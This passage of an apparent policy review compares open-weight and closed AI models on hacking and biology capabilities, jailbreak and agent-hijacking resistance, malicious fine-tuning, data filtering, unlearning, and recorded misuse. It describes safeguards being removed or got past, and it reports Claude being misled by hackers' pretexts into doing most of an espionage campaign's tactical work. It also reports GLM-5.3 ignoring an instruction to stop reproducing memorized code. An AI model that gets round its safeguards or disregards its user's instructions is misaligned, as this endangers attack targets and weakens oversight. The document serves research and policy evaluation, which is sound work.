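AISI therefore puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag is fairly well supported, since two government bodies matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model. The narrowing is less certain, because the two ranges overlap and the earlier one comes from internal tests. AISI also treats its network results as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, AISI can't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 also struggled with long attacks in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, where it often completed the early stages but did not finish any of the multi-stage scenarios.

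The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that would help only with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes. The cost of running a model on private machines could be quite different.

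CAISI's individual scores show how much the gap depends on the test. All of them are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
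| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GPQA Diamond can't reveal much of a gap because every model scores above 90%. PortBench is more informative because CAISI wrote it and has kept it private, so developers could not have trained their models on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate the lag.

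### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways and got very different results. First, it sent 30 requests for help with hacking, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which take many steps to turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of these.

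The second result is probably the better guide to what a competent criminal could get from the model, because a criminal can leave out the malicious purpose. But security teams do the same work on their own systems, so the tests can't establish how many refusals would be ideal.

SaferAI, a non-profit that opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, got a result closer to CAISI's second one. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. This contrast seems sharper than CAISI's mixed findings, but both can be true if GLM-5.2 refuses people who announce bad intentions and helps nearly everyone else.

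CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals than the American models, but not that its answers would work in a laboratory.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to make an AI agent obey them instead of its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps adjusting its attacks to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This protection should survive open release better than refusals do, because it protects the person running the model,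 who has no reason to train it away.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. The institutes released it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

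In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeded seven times in ten would need only two attempts. However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and repeated failures would be riskier in real life, because the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack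 small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in.

Kimi K3's lag also varies a great deal between subjects, so its lag in hacking is evidently a poor guide to its lag in other dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared it with several Claude models on tasks useful for surveillance and warfare. In one test, the models had to work out where people lived from a week of their social media posts. Kimi K3's typical error was 26 km, compared with 20 km for the best Claude model. The gap was much wider when they had to work out where a photograph was taken, with typical errors of 385 km for Kimi K3 and 37 km for the best Claude model. In a third test, the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Opus 5's software hit the target on 20% of launches,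 and Kimi K3's on 1.6%. Anthropic designed these tests and has an interest in showing that its models lead, but the variation between tasks would be hard to explain by bias alone.

### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights straight away. The company had taken GLM-5.2's base model and given it more training, including practice at finding security flaws. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

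On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in programs, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5. The lead amounts to about ten of the test's 1,507 tasks and could be chance, since Z.ai ran the test only once. On ExploitBench, which requires a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below the 78.0% listed for Fable 5 and the 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5 instead, so it is unclear which Anthropic model was tested.

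On a third test, ExploitGym, much of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 in the two-hour test came from speed. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model writes, so faster models could do more before time ran out. Z.ai used a speed of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. In six hours, long enough for Kimi K3 to write about as much as GLM-5.3 writes in two, Kimi K3 solved 70, still fewer than GLM-5.3 solved in two.

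Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen quote an expert who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, after eleven days.

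Later tests suggest that the delay gave defenders a short head start but did little to make the published model refuse harmful requests. In September, Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

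They also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reproduces the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to establish which is better. In a less formal trial, a researcher supervised GLM-5.3 for less than an hour over a day, and it found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

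Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had publicly justified keeping Mythos Preview private, so it benefits if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But other testers support the main findings. CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, rating GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

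Irregular also tested the published weights in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. This suggests that GLM-5.3 was around eight months behind closed models on long attacks, compared with about four on building a single exploit, if Mythos Preview is the right comparison for the latter. AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones.

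Irregular found a problem that affects many of these tests. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model had often memorized the original code and could spot what had changed. Memorization contributed to roughly 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed. Closed models do this too, so it probably distorts the scores more than the comparison between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorized code after Irregular told it not to. That is a concern for anyone who plans to use it as an agent, but without the same test on closed models, we can't tell whether it has anything to do with openness.

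### Closed models that fail the same tests

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model's safeguards strong, so the contrast between GLM-5.3 and Claude doesn't show that closed models in general are hard to misuse. FAR.AI's count is hard to compare with Anthropic's result, because it isn't a success rate and many of the prompts could be variations on one idea.

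Models from different closed developers also score differently on ordinary safety tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected scores from HELM Safety, a group of standard tests on which the best possible score is 1. The models are old now, but the pattern is useful.

| Model | Weights | Average safety score | Score on harmful requests (HarmBench) |
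|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The two best models and the worst were all closed. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick was level with Google's closed model. Whether a model's weights were public did not predict its score very well.

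### Separating openness from everything else

Most of the 2026 tests compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they can't separate the effect of publishing the weights from the effects of the developers' priorities and each country's laws and business conditions.

Testing Western open-weight models helps separate the effect of openness from that of country of origin. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh, included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra alongside two Chinese models. Claude Opus 4.8 was safer than all three, so the gap is not limited to Chinese models. But Anthropic's models are among the hardest to misuse, and a comparison with Grok might have had a different result. The study also attributes part of the gap to what the models reveal in their written reasoning.

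How testers run the models also affects the results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any filters, as a private user might. It warns that Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. For closed models, CAISI changed the settings according to what it wanted to measure.

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | System-level safeguards on closed models |
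|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2's abilities | Downloaded weights | Off |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2's refusals and resistance to hijacking | Downloaded weights, no added filters | On, as for the public |
| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3's abilities | Tested before the weights were due to be public | Off |
| Fasano and colleagues, attempts to bypass safeguards | GLM-5.3 | On |

Testing a closed model with its safeguards off shows the most it can do, which is the right figure for measuring lag. But members of the public can't turn the safeguards off. An attacker using the public version of Opus 4.8 may get results far below its 38.1% score on ExploitBench, because filters may interrupt the work. The same attacker can get GLM-5.3's full performance by downloading it. An open-weight model can therefore be several months behind and still be the most useful hacking tool available to someone without special access.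 Lag figures alone may understate how much open-weight models help attackers.

The refusal tests have the opposite limitation, because they compare a closed model plus its filters with an open-weight model alone. They measure what users would encounter in practice, but they cannot measure how well either developer trained its model to refuse. CAISI also left the open-weight models' trained refusals in place. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models, since users can remove those refusals by changing the weights.

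Governments' choices about what to test and publish have also left gaps. Until 2026, the UK institute's published evaluations covered only American systems, according to Just Security. In the United States, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The joint report on Kimi K3 showed that the institutes can publish within days.

A cleaner comparison would test models from a single company. OpenAI could run the same tests on gpt-oss and a closed model of similar ability, with and without filters. Z.ai could let testers send the same requests to GLM-5.3 through its own service and to a downloaded copy. In the second experiment, the developer, country and model would be the same, so any difference in refusals would come from the safeguards that Z.ai can apply only on its own servers.

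## Experiments on removing and preserving safeguards

Tests of a model as released can't show what people could do with it after changing its weights, so some researchers have tried to measure what a changed model can do. Others have looked for safeguards that survive such changes.

### Why refusals give only a lower bound

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests as downloaded gives only a lower bound on how much it could be misused, as CAISI acknowledged of its own results. Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge, without removing that knowledge, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of training examples can undo this training.

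OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. One set of questions covers the five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI puts the human expert score at about 20%. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

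This mistake is probably more serious for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) measured the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The gap between the two versions widened as the models got bigger. That makes sense, since small models have little dangerous knowledge for safeguards to suppress. These models are old, but the trend suggests that refusal tests are least informative for the frontier models at the centre of the dispute.

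An attacker doesn't need to know how to retrain a model, either. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can publish an altered copy that everyone else can download. They divide possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with as many resources as a developer.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers wanted to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with the model. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built a comparable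 model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods and did not release the altered models.

They first trained the model until it refused almost nothing, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised searching the web and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, among other things. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI's policy on severe risks also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but the researchers left this area out because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near dangerous in that respect.

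They compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, to check absolute risk, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they also compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to assess marginal risk. In those tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent an attacker who had found a way round its safeguards.

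| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (Tacit Knowledge) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Fixing experiments that went wrong (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher |
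| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. Neither helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the hacking tests, and it usually failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program on a private machine, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

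Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of laboratory know-how, whereas Wallace and colleagues found that their fine-tuned version scored one point above o3. The two figures may refer to different versions of the model. Either way, the open-weight model scored very close to the closed one.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology, and wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, Wallace,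 Watkins and colleagues (2026) reworded this passage to conclude that the net new harm was "limited".

### What a developer's own worst-case test can establish

If a developer makes its model dangerous in such a test, an attacker with similar resources probably can too. If the developer fails, that is weaker evidence that an attacker would also fail. Simulated tampering only raises the lower bound on what people could extract from the weights, since somebody else may do better, although Tse and colleagues describe it as giving a "tighter" upper bound. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own attempt could have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. They also did not try giving the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An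 attacker could make up for all of these gaps years later, with better methods.

The comparison with other open-weight models is more reassuring. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they underestimated how dangerous the models could become. That error makes gpt-oss look worse, so it does not undermine the finding that the release added little danger. But they also warn that a series of small additions could eventually cross a dangerous threshold, which is the moving-baseline problem again.

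The weakest part of the evidence is the "High" threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had fully dealt with five of the six urgent ones, all except a request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them.

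OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests METR discusses, all except ProtocolQA. A score below o3's is therefore reassuring only if o3 itself was safely below a sensible threshold, which outsiders can't check. METR was also working under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

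The study also reflects only the state of AI in 2025. By April 2026, a pre-release version of the closed model GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on the knowledge tests run by SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had also tested gpt-oss. A developer whose open-weight model reached that level could no longer point to the gap between its model and human experts. Wallace and colleagues had already written that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued.

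### Whether other developers have done the same

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

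Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared the company's 32-billion-parameter coding model with three other open-weight models and found that it generally did no better on dangerous tasks. The report acknowledges that Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a poor reason, since one expert can share an altered model with everyone else. The omission probably mattered little for such a modest model, and Meta says it intends to include fine-tuning in future.

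Thinking Machines came closer in July 2026 with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking, and found them no more helpful than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. However, the company published no scores from the fine-tuning study, and it describes removing refusals but not the further training in dangerous skills that OpenAI attempted. It also sells a fine-tuning service, so it gains when people customise open models.

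Z.ai helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open release. Their description of Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 mentions safety evaluations and early access for security partners, but not worst-case fine-tuning.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising way to make a safeguard last, because an attacker then has to teach the model the missing material.

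The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien and others, including Casper. They removed biology text with both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data, and the resulting models did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), or about 300 million tokens, and the models still did poorly on questions about biological threats. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

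Ten thousand steps probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 5,000 times as much to spend. The $200 attack failed, so a successful one would cost more, but nobody knows how much more. The models were also small. Each step costs more on a larger model, but a larger model might need fewer steps, and the essay reports no known rigorous study of how this changes with size.

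OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This is probably because a model can learn a subject from half of the available papers. Developers who want this protection may have to remove nearly everything on a topic, which would make the model less useful to biologists.

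Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. That is a serious weakness now that models can search the web, although a model that knows nothing about a subject may be bad at finding the right paper. For models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, filtering may not even remove the knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes recovering harmful knowledge from such models with common techniques.

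### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. In one approach, they simulate attacks on the weights during training and adjust the model until those attacks work less well. The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of model, the best protection lasts only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. This is partly because developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and an outsider can choose a different one. Methods that resist attacks for longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

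Unlearning changes a model's weights to suppress dangerous knowledge it already has, so a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating the expensive early training. But the results have been poor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that attackers can reverse unlearning by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject were enough. Those examples can't have taught the model anything dangerous, so the knowledge must still have been there.

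Unlearning may still be useful in combination with filtering. O'Brien's team found that some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous text supplied in its prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But that protection also disappeared when the researchers tampered with the model.

A newer idea is to store selected capabilities in separate parts of the model during training, so the developer can leave those parts out when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues cite July 2026 work on this by Anthropic researchers, which has so far succeeded only at small scale.

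For now, filtering is the best of these options for biology, but none of them protects much against hacking, because it overlaps too much with ordinary programming. Even for biology, Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make tampering hard enough to stop a determined attacker. They suggest that the difficulty of collecting suitable training data might hold some attackers back, but nobody has shown that it does.

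### Closed models can be patched, but also stolen

The developer of a closed model has less need for safeguards that survive retraining, because its customers don't receive the weights. It can also update, restrict or withdraw the model, as Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). It needs these powers because its safeguards also fail. Bengio and colleagues examined developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and found that attackers using specially designed inputs got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a closed provider that discovers such an attack can fix the flaw for every customer.

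This advantage depends on keeping the weights secret, since a thief could run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or later patches. A stolen model could be more dangerous than an openly published one, because it would probably be more capable and its developer might have left dangerous knowledge in the weights, relying on filters to control access.

Open release is still riskier in one important way, because it gives the model to every attacker immediately and with certainty. A thief might fail, and a successful one would have reasons to keep the copy private, such as avoiding detection or staying ahead of rivals. No theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, but that is only modest reassurance, because a company might not notice or announce one.

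Leading closed developers take the risk of model theft seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported strengthening their security in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that new models might help someone make biological weapons. Malicious fine-tuning would be a sensible test for these models too, because developers could use it to estimate what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

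### What the 2026 papers propose, and what they leave unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern training data. Researchers can't yet predict which documents give a model which abilities, or whether a model could work out something dangerous from harmless text. If it could, filtering would become less effective as models got better at reasoning. Thinking Machines shares this worry but thinks filtering may work better in biology, because so much of the subject rests on specific experimental findings that a model could not easily deduce.

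Methods for testing safeguards are also immature. In most studies, researchers attack a model by fine-tuning it, but people can also weaken safeguards by compressing a model or merging it with another, sometimes by accident. A defence that survives one kind of change may fail against another, and no standard set of tests covers them all. No one has a practical way to test the thousands of altered models already in circulation.

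Other problems concern models that are only partly open. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. In experiments on small models, this was easy when the missing part was small. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's cooperation. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion. Researchers are also trying to put identifying marks in the weights so that investigators can trace altered copies, but a determined user can often remove the marks.

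Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what developers should do before a release. They would simulate tampering, give auditors full access to the model's weights and internal workings, and compare the model with tools people already have. They would repeat the relevant tests after any major change to training or to the tools the model can use. Requirements would be heaviest for open-weight models that surpassed the most capable closed models, and lightest for those well below that level.

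The results would place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the tests suggest | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Releases in stages, or only to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends the release |

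The green zone is stricter than current practice, because a developer could not rely on refusals to qualify for it. However, the boundaries between the zones are vague, because developers are expected to make a "holistic judgment" based on the model's abilities, its likely misusers, where people will use it and how well society could cope. OpenAI gave METR a similar answer when METR asked how it decided what counted as "High". A company under commercial pressure could run every recommended test and still interpret the results in its own favour. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. Failing that, they could show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

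## Recorded misuse and incidents

Malicious fine-tuning experiments can only estimate what someone might do with a model. The fullest accounts of actual misuse concern closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google monitor their own services and publish reports on the abuse they find. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI in scams, blackmail and fake sexual images is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

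### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used its own service and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

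The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

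Claude's mistakes made the operation less efficient. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the break-ins, but its records let it reconstruct the operation, ban the accounts and warn the organisations affected. It could not have done this if the group had been running a downloaded model on its own machines. A similar group could probably run such an operation with a downloaded model now, because GLM-5.2 is about as good at attacking simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

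### What closed providers have reported since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises the surveillance cases in it.

| Who used Claude | What Claude contributed | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic connects with the known group Midnight Blizzard | Helped run phishing, rebuilt malicious software that security products had detected, organised stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records taken from a North African authority |
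| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | Sped up the search for ways in, the takeover of systems and the extraction of data | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| A consultant to Mali's security authorities | Helped build a system that collects data from mobile operators | Dossiers on individuals |
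| A religious affairs intelligence office in China | Did work that had occupied many teams of analysts | Thousands of investigations a month |

According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also covers research that could have led to biological weapons, and Anthropic says it blocked that research.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence that people have done serious harm with a closed model, but they don't show how often this happens. The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. The stronger models' safeguards may work, or Anthropic may have missed some abuse. Either way, attackers did a great deal of damage without the most capable models, so open-weight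 models' lag of a few months behind the frontier may offer less protection than the figures suggest.

Anthropic reported banning 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds of them, roughly 560, had used AI to make hacking tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The count includes only the accounts Anthropic caught, so better detection would raise it even if no more people were misusing Claude.

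OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly concerns fraud and propaganda. One network, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT and OpenAI's API to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The models wrote advertisements, translated messages and powered a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it.

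In another case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described an effort that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about these local models only because this person also used ChatGPT.

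In June 2026, OpenAI reported two more influence campaigns, both probably from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the campaigns used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and presents its products as "democratic AI", so it benefits from drawing attention to Chinese misuse. However, its finding that the campaigns failed goes against that interest, which is some reason to trust it.

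### The attack on Taiwan's government

Nobody has publicly identified the AI model used in a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, though headlines attributed the attack to open-source AI. Dream, an Israeli security vendor, reported the attack on 12 August after recovering the hackers' working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the hackers' system ran up to eight agents at once over about four days. It mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents also targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

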